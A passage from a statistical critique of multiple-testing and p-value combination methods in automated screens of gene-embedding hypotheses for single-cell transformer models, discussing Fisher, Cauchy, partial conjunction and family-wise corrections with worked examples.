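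Running the shuffles separately in each tissue makes the random errors in estimating each null distribution independent, but the tests remain dependent because they use the same real labels and shared geometry. If the labels matched that geometry by chance, the p-value would be low in each tissue, even with millions of shuffles.

H17, a result about distance measures, may have this problem. Kendiukhov found that the same measure, the angle between gene vectors after subtracting their average, ranked first for both networks in all three tissues (p = 0.037). That p-value equals 1/27, the probability of three independent coincidences that each have a one-in-three chance. If Kendiukhov calculated it this way, the calculation assumes that agreement between the networks in one tissue is independent of agreement in the others. If agreement in one tissue guaranteed agreement in the others, the probability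 would be 1/3.

Kendiukhov also used Fisher's method within tissues, where the dependence is likely to be stronger. H47 used the number of loops in the graph of neighbouring genes to predict regulation. Of its 24 rows of results, 13 were significant at the 5% level. After Fisher's method combined the rows within each domain-split, all six domain-splits were significant. If the rows were spread evenly, each combined p-value came from four tests on the same tissue and kind of split, and these tests probably differed only in layer or seed.

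The immune p-value of 6.8×10⁻⁸ for H31 is also a Fisher combination. If it came from permutation tests with at most 200 shuffles each, it must combine at least six tests, because the combined p-value from five can't be lower than 7.3×10⁻⁸. This p-value probably overstates the evidence for a signal in immune tissue, though the signal may well be real.

### Ways to combine dependent p-values

Brown's correction keeps Fisher's statistic, X², but changes the distribution it is compared with. Dependence between tests leaves the mean of X² at 2k, but positive correlations increase its variance, V. The correction divides X² by c = V/(4k) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k/c degrees of freedom. For independent tests, V is 4k and c is 1, so the correction reduces to Fisher's original method. For 12 identical tests, c is 12, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom, and the combined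 p-value is 0.05, the same as for each test alone.

For a case between these extremes, suppose 12 layers each have p = 0.05, and the logarithms of their p-values have pairwise correlations of 0.8. Brown's correction then gives a combined p-value of about 0.04, compared with 0.0000011 if the layers were independent. But to use the correction, the researcher has to know the correlations under the null hypothesis. The 0.929 from the companion screen can't be used, because it describes the order of genes along an axis, not the p-values of a test. The corrected distribution is also an approximation, and *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* notes that the exact one has no closed formula.

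Other methods are designed to work without estimates of the correlations. The Cauchy combination converts each p-value into tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the results, and converts the average back into a p-value. Very small p-values become very large numbers, so they dominate the average. According to *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), the method is exact both when the tests are independent and when their p-values always rise and fall together. Twelve copies of 0.05 therefore give 0.05. Three p-values of 1/161 give 1/161, or 0.0062, whereas Fisher's method gives 3.17×10⁻⁵.

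The Cauchy combination loses some power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (Gui, 2023) proves that the method becomes equivalent to Bonferroni's at very strict significance levels for a common kind of dependence, which includes imperfectly correlated normal test statistics. For p-values of 10⁻⁶, 0.5 and 0.5, both methods give 3×10⁻⁶, three times the smallest. The paper's simulations suggest that the Cauchy combination can have notably more power than Bonferroni when extreme results tend to occur together.

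A p-value close to 1 causes a different problem, which *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness* (Fang, 2021) describes as a large negative penalty. If two tissues have p = 0.001 and a third has p = 0.9999, the Cauchy combination gives 0.9996, while Fisher's method gives 0.00011. Permutation tests can produce a p-value of exactly 1 when every shuffled dataset scores at least as high as the real one, which could easily happen with a measure that ranks true pairs below false ones. Fang proposes a modification to limit the penalty.

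The harmonic mean divides the number of p-values by the sum of their reciprocals. It also gives most weight to the smallest p-values, but values near 1 don't cause problems. According to *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024), it needs a correction even for independent tests, whereas the Cauchy method does not. Neither method is reliable under every kind of dependence. The same paper describes a case where simulations suggest that both give p-values that are too small.

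Vovk and Wang showed that doubling the ordinary average of the p-values gives a valid combined p-value however the tests depend on one another. The method is weak when only one tissue has an effect. For p-values of 10⁻⁶, 0.5 and 0.5, it gives 0.67. For the 12 copies of 0.05, it gives 0.10, twice what it should be, because the doubling is needed for the worst possible dependence.

The last option is to permute the combined statistic. The researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer, seed and tissue, calculates Fisher's X² for each shuffled dataset, and ranks the real X² among the shuffled values. Layers that are nearly identical in the real data stay nearly identical in the shuffled data, so the null distribution accounts for their dependence. To get the p-values that go into each X², the researcher can rank every shuffled score among the others, which avoids a second round of shuffling.

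This is probably the best choice for results from one network, if the same shuffle can be applied in every tissue. Label shuffling, for example, has to reassign the same gene pairs in each tissue, so the tissues must share a set of genes. The combined p-value again cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.0062 for H24 with 160 shuffles. Reaching 3.17×10⁻⁵ would take more than 31,000 shuffles, each scored in all three tissues.

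### Testing for an effect in every tissue

All of these corrections still test the global null, so they can't show that an effect is present in more than one tissue. Benjamini and Heller introduced the partial conjunction test for that purpose in 2008. Its null hypothesis is that fewer than u of n tests have a real effect, so rejecting it is evidence that at least u of them do.

The procedure discards the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. With three tissues, u = 1 discards nothing, and Wang and Owen (2015) point out in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* that this is ordinary meta-analysis. For u = 2, the procedure discards the smallest p-value and combines the other two. For u = 3, only the largest p-value is left, which is the p-value for the claim that the effect holds in all three tissues.

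The method works because if fewer than u effects are real, at least n − u + 1 of the null hypotheses are true. The method keeps the n − u + 1 largest p-values. Ranked from smallest to largest, each is at least as large as the corresponding p-value from any set of n − u + 1 true nulls. Combining them therefore can't give a smaller result than combining the p-values from the true nulls, which would itself give a valid p-value. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) specifies that the combining method must suit the dependence in every group of n − u + 1 p-values. Fisher's method would therefore still be a problem for u = 2. For u = 3, only one p-value remains, so dependence between the tissues doesn't matter.

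If the three p-values for H24 really were 1/161, the partial conjunction p-value for all three tissues would be 0.0062. This is about 200 times larger than the published figure, but it is still significant at the 5% level and supports the more interesting claim that there is an effect in all three tissues. With p-values of 10⁻⁶, 0.5 and 0.5, the partial conjunction p-value is 0.50. The table compares the methods on the examples above.

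| Method | Twelve copies of 0.05 | Three p-values of 1/161 | 10⁻⁶, 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.0000011 | 0.000032 | 0.000033 |
| Bonferroni (smallest p × number of tests) | 0.60 | 0.019 | 0.000003 |
| Cauchy, or harmonic mean without correction | 0.050 | 0.0062 | 0.000003 |
| Twice the average | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| Partial conjunction, effect in every test | 0.050 | 0.0062 | 0.50 |

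A researcher can also use partial conjunction tests to estimate how many tissues have an effect. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses them to count the datasets on which one language-processing method outperforms another. The researcher tests whether at least u datasets have an effect, starting at u = 1 and increasing u by one until a test is not significant. Suppose four independent datasets have p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. With Fisher's method, the partial conjunction p-values for u = 1 to 4 are 0.00006, 0.0035, 0.037 and 0.20. The researcher can say with 95% confidence that at least three datasets have an effect, though the tests don't identify which three.

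This sequence of tests needs no further correction. If exactly two datasets had an effect, the count could be too high only if the test for u = 3 gave a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Heller (2012), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, shows that the count from Fisher's method matches the count from a more general procedure that Goeman and Solari designed for exploratory research.

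Kendiukhov's rule for a robust finding, which covers all three tissues and both kinds of split, is close to a partial conjunction test. A formal version would take the largest of six p-values, one for each combination of tissue and split. To get a valid p-value for each combination, a researcher would first have to combine its layers and seeds, preferably by permuting them together.

Requiring an effect in every tissue lowers power. If an effect is real in all three tissues and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, three independent tests will all detect it only 51% of the time. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) describes requiring an effect in every study as the most natural requirement and the one with the least power. In its simulation, every hypothesis had a real effect in all four studies. As the number of hypotheses rose towards 250,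 the power to detect an effect in all four studies fell rapidly towards zero, while the power for one, two or three studies stayed fairly stable.

Wang and Owen found that more powerful tests exist, but with these tests a smaller p-value in one study can make the overall result less significant. They think this usually makes the tests too unreasonable to use.

The loss is especially large when a search tests many hypotheses. For H24, Fisher's combined p-value of 3.17×10⁻⁵ would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 141 hypotheses, but 0.0062 would not. Because 0.0062 is the smallest p-value that 160 permutations can give, the failure would reflect the number of permutations rather than a weak effect.

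A two-stage design can also recover some power. *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension* (2012) gives the example of a study that tests a million genetic variants, followed by a second study of the 200 most promising. A variant might have p = 0.025/1,000,000 in the first study and 0.025/200 in the second. Each is strong evidence given the number of tests in its study, but the larger p-value, 0.000125, is weak evidence when judged against a million hypotheses. The paper's alternative procedures account for the selection between stages, so the variant counts as replicated. A screen of gene embeddings could likewise search one tissue and test only the best candidates in another.

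### When Fisher's method is the right choice

Fisher's method works well when the studies are independent and the question is whether any of them has an effect. Fang describes it as suited to frequent signals, where many of the studies have an effect, though each effect may be small. Suppose five groups each trained their own network on separate data, tested the same hypothesis, and obtained p = 0.10. No result is significant alone, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.011. Taking the largest p-value would give 0.10 and miss the accumulated evidence.

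Stouffer's method, which converts the p-values to normal scores and adds the scores, can do slightly better than Fisher's when the effect is about equally strong in every study. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* gives an example with two normal test statistics in which Stouffer's method is the most powerful way to combine them.

In a screen like Kendiukhov's, Fisher's method could also serve as a first filter to decide which hypotheses should get more computing time. It would be useful for the filter to let through an effect confined to immune tissue, because such an effect would be worth following up. Positive dependence would also let through some extra false leads, but that is tolerable if a later test on new data removes them.

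## Family-wise control and the screen of 183 hypotheses

An initial screen can let through some false positives, but readers of a finished list of findings usually want a limit on them. In the companion screen, *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations*, Kendiukhov tested 183 hypotheses about scGPT and states as a limitation that he applied no family-wise correction across them.

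None of the screen's permutation tests used enough shuffles to pass a Bonferroni correction for 183 tests, so all of them would have failed it even if the effects were real.

### How the companion screen worked

The companion screen used the same kind of automated loop as the screen of 141, running for 63 rounds across 13 topics on immune cells from the same atlas. Most of the biological tests used only 195 genes, because the others had no name that the annotation databases recognise or no entry in scGPT's vocabulary. Kendiukhov repeated some analyses with three seeds, which determined the cells sampled but left the genes and the trained network the same.

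The main tool was singular value decomposition, which finds the direction along which the gene vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Kendiukhov treated these directions as axes and asked which genes lay at their two ends. To test whether interacting proteins lie together on an axis, he took the 52 genes at each end and counted the known interacting pairs with both members at the same end. He then shuffled the gene names among the vectors and counted again. On the second axis, the share was 22.6% for the real names and 12.4% for the shuffled ones, averaged over layers.

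The paper reports that the first axis separates genes for secreted proteins from genes for proteins that stay inside the cell. The next few axes place interacting proteins together. Together, six axes separate transcription factors from their targets with an AUROC of 0.744. Identifying which factor regulates which target is much harder, with an AUROC of at most 0.602.

The loop promoted a positive finding only if it passed at least one permutation-based null model. If all 183 null hypotheses were true and each was tested once at the 5% level, about nine findings would pass by chance. Trying a second null model would give each hypothesis another chance to pass. Requiring findings to pass every null model would instead make false positives less likely. Kendiukhov did not always rely on the easier null model. He lists the rings among the negative findings because they failed against rewired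 graphs.

### How many shuffles a correction needs

The Bonferroni threshold for 183 tests is 0.05/183, or about 0.00027. With B shuffles, the smallest possible permutation p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a test needs at least 3,659 shuffles to reach the threshold. The companion screen used between 100 and 1,000 shuffles, so its smallest valid p-value was 1/1001, almost four times the threshold.

By the same arithmetic, a finding based on B shuffles can pass Bonferroni's limit only if the family has at most (B + 1)/20 tests, which is 5 tests for 100 shuffles, 25 for 500 and 50 for 1,000. Holm's method has the same restriction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could have yielded findings among the 183 tests, but only if at least 4 passed at once with 1,000 shuffles per test, or at least 37 with 100 shuffles per test.

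Correcting the p-values as printed would be a mistake, because Kendiukhov calculated them as b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1). As a result, the table for specific regulator–target pairs gives 0.000 at eight of the 12 layers, which would pass any correction. The p-values at the other four layers are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 shuffles. If so, the zeros should be 1/201, or about 0.005, which becomes 0.91 when multiplied by 183.

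Running more shuffles would have taken little compute because the vectors were already stored. The minimum of 3,659 shuffles would be a poor choice because it is enough only if no shuffled dataset matches the real score. One match would raise the requirement to 7,319. With 20,000 shuffles, a result could still pass with four matches.

Other researchers have taken this minimum p-value into account when choosing the number of permutations. *HistoAtlas* (2026), which links the appearance of tumour tissue to molecular data and patient survival, uses 5,000 permutations for an analysis whose p-values come only from permutation. It uses 1,000 for another analysis, on the grounds that a minimum of about 0.001 is low enough for the number of tests in each family.

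The number of subjects can also limit how small a p-value can be. *Spatial Neighboring Scattering Transform* (2026) describes a study that compares 3,234 combinations of channels and frequencies in brain recordings from nine people. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only the signs and ranks of the nine differences, so its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2⁹, or 0.0039. The Bonferroni threshold for significance would be 0.000015. The paper therefore rejects the Wilcoxon test as unable to produce any significant result and uses a t-test instead.

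That reason is correct for Bonferroni and Holm but overstated for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which the study used. Under that procedure, if at least 253 combinations had reached the Wilcoxon test's minimum p-value, all of them would have passed. The t-test has no such minimum, but with nine people its extreme p-values depend heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

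### The reported results against the limit

Adjusted p-values make the comparison easier. Bonferroni's method multiplies the ordinary p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. A result passes if its adjusted p-value is at most 0.05. The table gives the permutation p-values recalculated with the ones added.

| Result in the companion screen | Printed p-value | Recalculated p-value | Adjusted for 183 tests |
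|---|---|---|---|
| Secreted proteins on the first axis, 500 shuffles | 0.004 | 0.0060 | 1 |
| The same enrichment, Fisher's exact test | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.048 |
| Interacting proteins on the second axis, 10 of 12 layers, 500 shuffles | < 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.37 |
| Specific regulator–target pairs, first eight layers, probably 200 shuffles | 0.000 | 0.0050 | 0.91 |
| Transcription factors versus targets, 100 shuffles | < 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |
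| Interaction gradient over five bins | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1 |
| Decline of regulatory signal over 12 layers | 0.00000095 | at least 0.00098 if scores drift | at least 0.18 |

The secretory axis has two p-values that lead to opposite conclusions. Fisher's exact test, which is separate from Fisher's method of combining p-values, gives the probability that so many genes for secreted proteins would land at one end of the axis by chance. Its p-value is just below the significance limit, while the shuffle test's p-value is well above it.

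The two tests should have roughly agreed if they measured the same thing. With a true p-value of 0.00026, 500 shuffles would produce 0.13 matches on average, and the chance of two or more would be under 1%. The shuffle test therefore probably used a broader score, such as the strongest enrichment among several annotations. For example, testing eight cell compartments at both ends of the axis would give 16 chances, and 16 × 0.00026 is about 0.004. Kendiukhov does not explain the difference, but if a broader score is the reason, the shuffle p-value is the better one because it accounts for the choice among annotations.

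More shuffles would probably not bring this result's p-value below 0.00027. Two of the 500 shuffled datasets already matched the result, which would be very unlikely if its true p-value were that low.

The result for interacting proteins on the second axis is more promising. Their scores were 3.3 to 6.5 standard deviations above the shuffled average, depending on the layer. If the shuffled scores follow a normal distribution, the limit for 183 tests is about 3.46 standard deviations above that average, and the scores in 10 of the 12 layers exceed it. The normal approximation may be inaccurate this far into the tail, but here a few thousand more shuffles could show whether the scores pass the limit without it.

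### A perfect trend over five bins

For the interaction gradient, Kendiukhov sorted 3,092 protein pairs by their STRING database score and divided them into five bins. Average enrichment on the second axis rose with each bin, from 1.00 in the lowest to 5.02 in the highest, giving a rank correlation of 1.000 (p = 0.017).

Five values can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 orders. Two of these are perfect trends, one rising and one falling, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five bins is 2/120, or 0.017. Passing the limit for 183 tests would take at least eight bins, because a perfect trend over seven gives 2/5,040, or 0.0004.

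Binning discards most of the information. A researcher could calculate the trend over all 3,092 pairs instead of ranking five averages, then repeat the calculation with shuffled gene names. Shuffling genes rather than pairs is important because the pairs are drawn from only 195 genes and are not independent. Even a successful test would not quite support the paper's description of the gradient as one of interaction strength, because STRING's score measures confidence that two proteins interact, and a weak interaction can be very well documented.

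### Treating twelve layers as twelve observations

The smallest p-values in the screen have a different problem. The AUROC for specific regulator–target pairs on axes five to seven falls from 0.602 at the first layer to 0.498 at the last. Its rank correlation with depth is −0.958, with a printed p-value of 9.5×10⁻⁷. Adjusting for 183 tests raises the p-value to 0.00017, which is still clearly significant.

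That p-value assumes that if depth did not matter, every ordering of the 12 scores would be equally likely. This is unrealistic, because neighbouring layers are so similar that their scores will be too, and a score that drifts at random can easily rise or fall for several layers in a row.

In a simple drift model, the score is equally likely to rise or fall at each of the 11 steps between layers. It moves in the same direction every time with probability 2/2¹¹, or 0.00098. If all orders of the 12 scores were equally likely, the probability of a perfect trend would be about 4×10⁻⁹. A perfect trend is the most extreme result possible, so under the drift model no trend over 12 layers can have a two-sided p-value below 0.00098, which becomes 0.18 after adjusting for 183 tests.

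Unlike coin flips, each step in the real scores might tend to continue in the direction of the one before, which would make long trends even more common. A better test would shuffle the gene names in the same way at every layer and compare the real trend with the shuffled ones. The scores do decline in this network, but the decline is much less surprising than its tiny p-value suggests.

The same objection applies to the paper's account of B-cell development. The distance between the vectors for BATF and PAX5, two regulators of B cells, falls from 18.3 to 5.1 over the layers, with p < 0.0001. Kendiukhov notes that he has not validated the B-cell results across seeds.

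Another very small p-value comes from 17 marker genes for four cell types. Markers for the same type are closer together than markers for different types, with an AUROC of 0.851 and p < 10⁻⁸ at every layer. A test with 1,000 or fewer shuffles cannot produce a p-value that small, so it must come from a formula. The 17 genes form 136 pairs, but each gene belongs to 16 of them, so a formula that treats the pairs as independent will exaggerate the evidence. The clustering may well still be real, since random groups of other genes gave an AUROC of 0.488, close to chance.

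No permutation test in the screen could give a p-value below 1/1001, so every p-value that passes the limit must come from a formula. Correcting the printed list would therefore favour the formulas over the permutation tests, although the formulas often depend on less realistic assumptions.

### H24 in a family of 141

The problem also affects H24, which compares scGPT with Geneformer in Kendiukhov's screen of 141 hypotheses. After adjustment for 141 tests, its combined p-value from Fisher's method is 0.0045, which supports alignment in at least one tissue. If the unadjusted p-value for alignment in all three tissues is 1/161, the same adjustment raises it to 0.88.

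The two claims need different numbers of shuffles. If no shuffle matches the real score, Fisher's method can pass the limit for 141 tests with only 63 shuffles per tissue, because it multiplies the three small p-values. The claim about all three tissues needs 2,819 shuffles per tissue, so the 0.88 is not evidence against the alignment.

### A maximum over the wrong list

For each hypothesis, the strict max-null audit in the screen of 141 takes the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores under each null model and keeps the highest. The audit sounds like a family-wise method because it uses a maximum, but that maximum is over the null models for one hypothesis, not over all the hypotheses.

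Family-wise control requires a threshold that accounts for all the hypotheses together. For one null model, the researcher shuffles the data, scores all 141 hypotheses and records the highest score. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these highest scores becomes the threshold. If no effects existed, the best score in the whole search would exceed this threshold only about 5% of the time.

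If the hypotheses were independent and their shuffled scores followed standard normal distributions, the 95th percentile for one hypothesis would be 1.64. The threshold from the highest scores would be 3.38, with a 5% chance that any true null exceeded it. The audit's threshold for a hypothesis can be above 1.64 if one of the null models preserves a confound, but it would be the same whether the search had 10 hypotheses or 10,000.

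### What belongs in the family

The limit of 0.00027 is based on a family of 183 hypotheses, but other family sizes are also reasonable. Testing each hypothesis separately at each of the 12 layers would make a family of 2,196 tests and require 43,919 shuffles. One could also combine the two screens into a family of 324, since both searched the same network. The secretory axis would then fail even by Fisher's exact test, because its adjusted p-value would rise from 0.048 to 0.084.

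One could instead treat each of the companion screen's 13 topics as a family. With about 14 hypotheses per topic, 279 shuffles would be enough. But this would allow a 5% chance of a false positive in each topic. If the topics were independent and had no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive across the screen would be 49%.

Researchers can avoid choosing a convenient family of hypotheses by fixing it before they see the results. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, studied networks that disable their own components and learn to predict the effects. He ran three experiments with families of four, two and three primary hypotheses, and applied Holm's method within each family. Seven of the nine hypotheses passed. The other two failed because the networks did not reliably learn which components depend on each other to work, and using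 their predictions did not clearly beat a simpler rule based on past measurements. He reported both as failures because he had decided beforehand that secondary results could not make up for a failed primary hypothesis.

His unit of analysis also prevents the kind of error that affects the depth trends. Each seed defined a separate synthetic network with its own hidden arrangement of components, and he reduced the many measurements on each network to a single score before testing. The tests therefore used 20 or 30 independent networks rather than hundreds of related measurements. With three separate families at 5% each, however, the chance of at least one false positive in the whole study could still be as high as 15%.

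*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning can produce broadly harmful behaviour in language models, goes further and argues that a hypothesis fixed before the run, with its own measurement, belongs to no family of tests. Correcting it against unrelated tests would guard "against a selection that never occurred". This argument is good if the concern is that researchers pick their best result from many, but it does not help a reader who wants to know the chance that a paper contains any false claims. If ten null hypotheses are all true, testing them independently at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive, even when every hypothesis was fixed in advance.

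The choice of which comparisons to correct together can change a result even when the unadjusted p-value stays the same. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), which studies feedback in automated theorem proving, the registered main comparison for one model has p = 0.004. It needs no correction if judged alone, but if it were grouped with the study's exploratory comparisons, its adjusted p-value would be 0.021 under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and 0.074 under Holm's. Judging it alone seems right because the researchers committed to it before adding the others.

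*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), on a test of whether language models give in to users, reports Holm's correction for three families of hypotheses. One result, an interaction involving position, is not significant when the family contains every comparison in the paper, but it is significant in the smaller family of primary hypotheses that the study adopts. The study prefers the smaller family because the largest one counts a repeated test as a new hypothesis, so researchers who replicate their own work would face a stricter threshold. This is a sensible objection, but a favourable family is more convincing when the researchers chose it in advance. Readers can at least compare the results for all three families, since the paper reports them.

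Researchers can register a correction and still fail to apply it. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) discloses that the original analysis code omitted the registered Holm correction. The researchers applied it later, and none of the registered conclusions changed. In a wider family of 16 tests, kept as an exploratory check, they rejected 15 null hypotheses. The narrow and wide families agreed, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

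A correction can also remove a result that was probably false. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests into families by the claim they support. In its main family of 16 tests, seven results are significant without correction and six with Holm's method. The result that drops out comes from a negative control, where the researchers expected no effect.

For a large set of similar tests, researchers may prefer a false discovery correction. Suppose the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set at 5%, declares 38 findings among 160 tests. The largest p-value among the 38 could be as high as 0.0119, compared with a Bonferroni limit of 0.0003. If the procedure's assumptions hold, at most 5% of the findings are false on average, or about two in a list of 38.

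Correcting for multiple tests normally makes a paper's claim harder to support, but it makes a claim of no difference easier to support, because fewer differences will be significant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, which are small parts of a network that can perform a task without the rest. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others, and argue that the circuits do not specialise by word frequency. Readers of such a claim need to know what the tests could have missed. They report that their transfer test, which tries each circuit on words of other frequencies, had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

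### Leaving exploratory tests uncorrected

In *EVAF*, Han (2026) applies no correction across the full set of comparisons. The paper tests a method for writing selected material from a conversation into a language model's weights. Han separates the main comparisons, which he specified before combining the results, from a large set of others that he labels descriptive or exploratory. He puts more weight on effect sizes and agreement between seeds.

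The main comparisons used only four seeds, and a two-sided Wilcoxon test on four differences cannot give a p-value below 0.125. One measure of the material's influence rose from 1% to 54%, but with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. A t-test gave p = 0.095, which Han reports as not significant. Correcting for multiple tests would add little until the study has more runs.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) leaves 18 tests uncorrected, arguing that a mechanical correction would be no more honest than reporting every effect size and standard error and telling readers to treat all the p-values as exploratory. If none of the 18 effects were real, there would be 0.9 false positives on average. The strongest finding (p < 0.0001) would survive a Bonferroni correction, so the paper could have reported adjusted p-values without losing that finding, and they would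 have helped readers judge the weaker ones.

Rothman made a broader case against corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that they rest on a universal null hypothesis, under which chance explains every association in the data. In his view, scientists have no reason to assume this, since they study nature in the belief that it has regularities to find. Corrections also cause researchers to miss real effects, and Rothman thought it better to follow some false leads than to overlook an important one.

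The loss of power he describes can be very large. If a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, that chance falls to about 17% at the stricter limit for 183 tests. Getting back to 80% would take about three times as much data.

The objection to the universal null is weaker. Holm's method controls the chance of a false positive whichever null hypotheses are true, so using it does not require assuming that they all are. It is also quite plausible that most are true in a machine-generated search. Kendiukhov tested 591 biological-process terms on the second axis and found no significant results.

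If a researcher would have reported an association whatever the result, there is a persuasive argument that the evidence for it should not depend on how many others the researcher examined. The argument fails if the researcher reported it because its result was among the best. If 183 independent null hypotheses are all true, the smallest p-value will be below 0.0038 half the time. A reader who sees only p = 0.004 therefore needs to know whether it came from the only test or was the smallest of 183 p-values.

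Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, think that effects of exactly zero are rarely the real concern, and that researchers should worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or exaggerating its size. They recommend a multilevel model, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each estimate towards the group average, moving noisy estimates the most. Bonferroni's method leaves the estimates unchanged and only sets a stricter threshold for significance.

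In the simplest version, the true effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ, while the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of σ. The model multiplies each estimate by

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose τ is 0.02, σ is 0.03 and the largest estimated gain in a search is 0.10. The multiplier is 0.31, so the estimate shrinks to 0.031. Its 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.063, so the gain is no longer clear. The original estimate would have to exceed 0.106 for the interval to exclude zero, which is about as strict as Bonferroni's method for 141 tests. If the true effects varied more, with τ at 0.06, an estimate of 0.066 would be enough. The threshold is therefore higher when most of the variation looks like noise, and the shrinkage also reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest result.

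This approach would work well for the part of the 141-hypothesis screen that measures gains in AUROC. It would be difficult to apply to the companion screen, whose results include odds ratios, correlations and distances with no common scale. The model must also include the failed results, because it uses them along with the successes to estimate how much the true effects vary. If most effects are close to zero and a few are large, a model that assumes a single bell-shaped distribution will shrink the large ones too much.

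Rothman's argument for leaving tests uncorrected fits the companion screen best if the screen's results are leads for further study. Missing a real pattern in gene vectors could be a serious loss, and checking a false one takes fairly little work. But according to the abstract, the findings "demonstrate that biological transformers do not merely memorize gene statistics", while according to the limitations section, some enrichments might not survive a false discovery correction. Rothman's argument does not justify claims as strong as the one in the abstract.

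## Hypotheses chosen after seeing earlier results

Corrections such as Bonferroni's assume that the researcher could have listed the tests before seeing any results. In Kendiukhov's screen of 141 hypotheses, the language model chose each round of tests after reading the earlier results, so there was no such list. The later tests may be ones that already looked promising on the same data, so the average of 7 false positives among 141 true null hypotheses no longer holds.

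If every test uses new data, a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of being rejected at the 0.05 level, even if earlier results prompted the test. On reused data, a Bonferroni correction has to cover every test the search could have run, not only those it did run. Suppose a search runs ten tests, and each choice depends on which earlier tests were significant. The first test is fixed, the second is one of two, the third is one of four, and so on, which makes 1,023 possible tests. The significance threshold for each test is therefore 0.05/1,023, or about 0.00005, instead of the 0.005 that would apply to ten tests fixed in advance.

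This is a worst case, since many of the 1,023 tests would be similar. But the language model in the screen also read effect sizes, which can take far more than two values, so nobody could count the tests it might have proposed.

### How the screen arrived at H123

The main turning point in the screen was H70, the triangle-defect measure, which compares the three distances within each trio of neighbouring genes at several neighbourhood sizes. After H70 passed its null model, Kendiukhov judged nearly every later hypothesis by how much it improved on H70. These later hypotheses numbered 71, half of the screen.

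If chance had put a different measure ahead at that point, the second half of the screen would have consisted of different tests. If luck inflated H70's score, later measures had a harder target to beat on the same data. But with H70 as the baseline, a measure that duplicated its information would appear useless even if it was the better of the two.

H116 combined clusters of neighbouring genes with TRRUST's records of activation and repression. It raised the AUROC by 0.078 over H70 and passed in all six domain-splits. Kendiukhov calls it the first hypothesis to pass in all six, although he reports that H70 and H91 did too. H123 then refined H116 on the same tissues and databases, with a gain of 0.094. Its tests used stricter shuffles, such as one that rearranged the activation and repression signs while keeping each factor's identity. These shuffles test for additional confounds, but they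 do not correct for the search having proposed H123 because H116 did well on the same data.

Later variants added information from other databases. The raw gain rose as high as 0.134, but the number of domain-splits that passed fell to 2 of 9 for H127 and 0 of 9 for H130 and H138. Kendiukhov attributes the drop to overlap between the added annotations and what the null models preserve. Naming H123 as the strongest finding means picking the best of a series of related variants, which is a further round of selection.

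Results from the external lung dataset, which Kendiukhov calls held out, appear throughout the search, and the language model read them before proposing new hypotheses. The dataset therefore played a part in choosing which tests to run, though it wasn't used to tune individual tests.

The loop did retest some of its leads. H108, a way of matching genes between the two networks, passed in two of three tissues, but when H109 repeated it with more seeds, only 2 of 9 rows passed. A retest on overlapping data can expose a weak result, although passing one is much less informative than failing it. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the search was "greedy", meaning that it pursued whatever looked best at the time. He mentions this only as a reason it may have missed real signals, but it is also a reason to expect false ones.

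### Why a single test can mislead

Gelman and Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that a researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple-testing problem if different data would have led to a different test. Suppose an analyst plots the gene vectors for three tissues, notices that regulatory pairs seem closest together in immune tissue, and tests only that tissue. The false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, if there is no real effect, the tissues are independent, and the analyst always tests the best-looking one. Having run only one test, the analyst may sincerely believe that no correction is needed.

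Freedman demonstrated a more extreme case in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and used 50 of the columns to predict the other one. The first regression correctly showed no overall relationship (p = 0.53), and one predictor was significant at the 5% level. He then kept the 15 predictors that were significant at the 25% level and reran the regression on the same rows. The overall p-value fell to 0.0005, and 6 of the 15 predictors were significant at the 5% level. The formulas for the second regression assume that the 15 predictors were fixed in advance, so they don't account for the 35 he dropped.

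Refining a promising measure has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent measures, none of which is related to regulation, and their scores follow a standard normal distribution. A score above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The researcher then refines the best measure, and the new score has a correlation of 0.9 with the old one.

| Test | Average score | Chance of passing at 5% |
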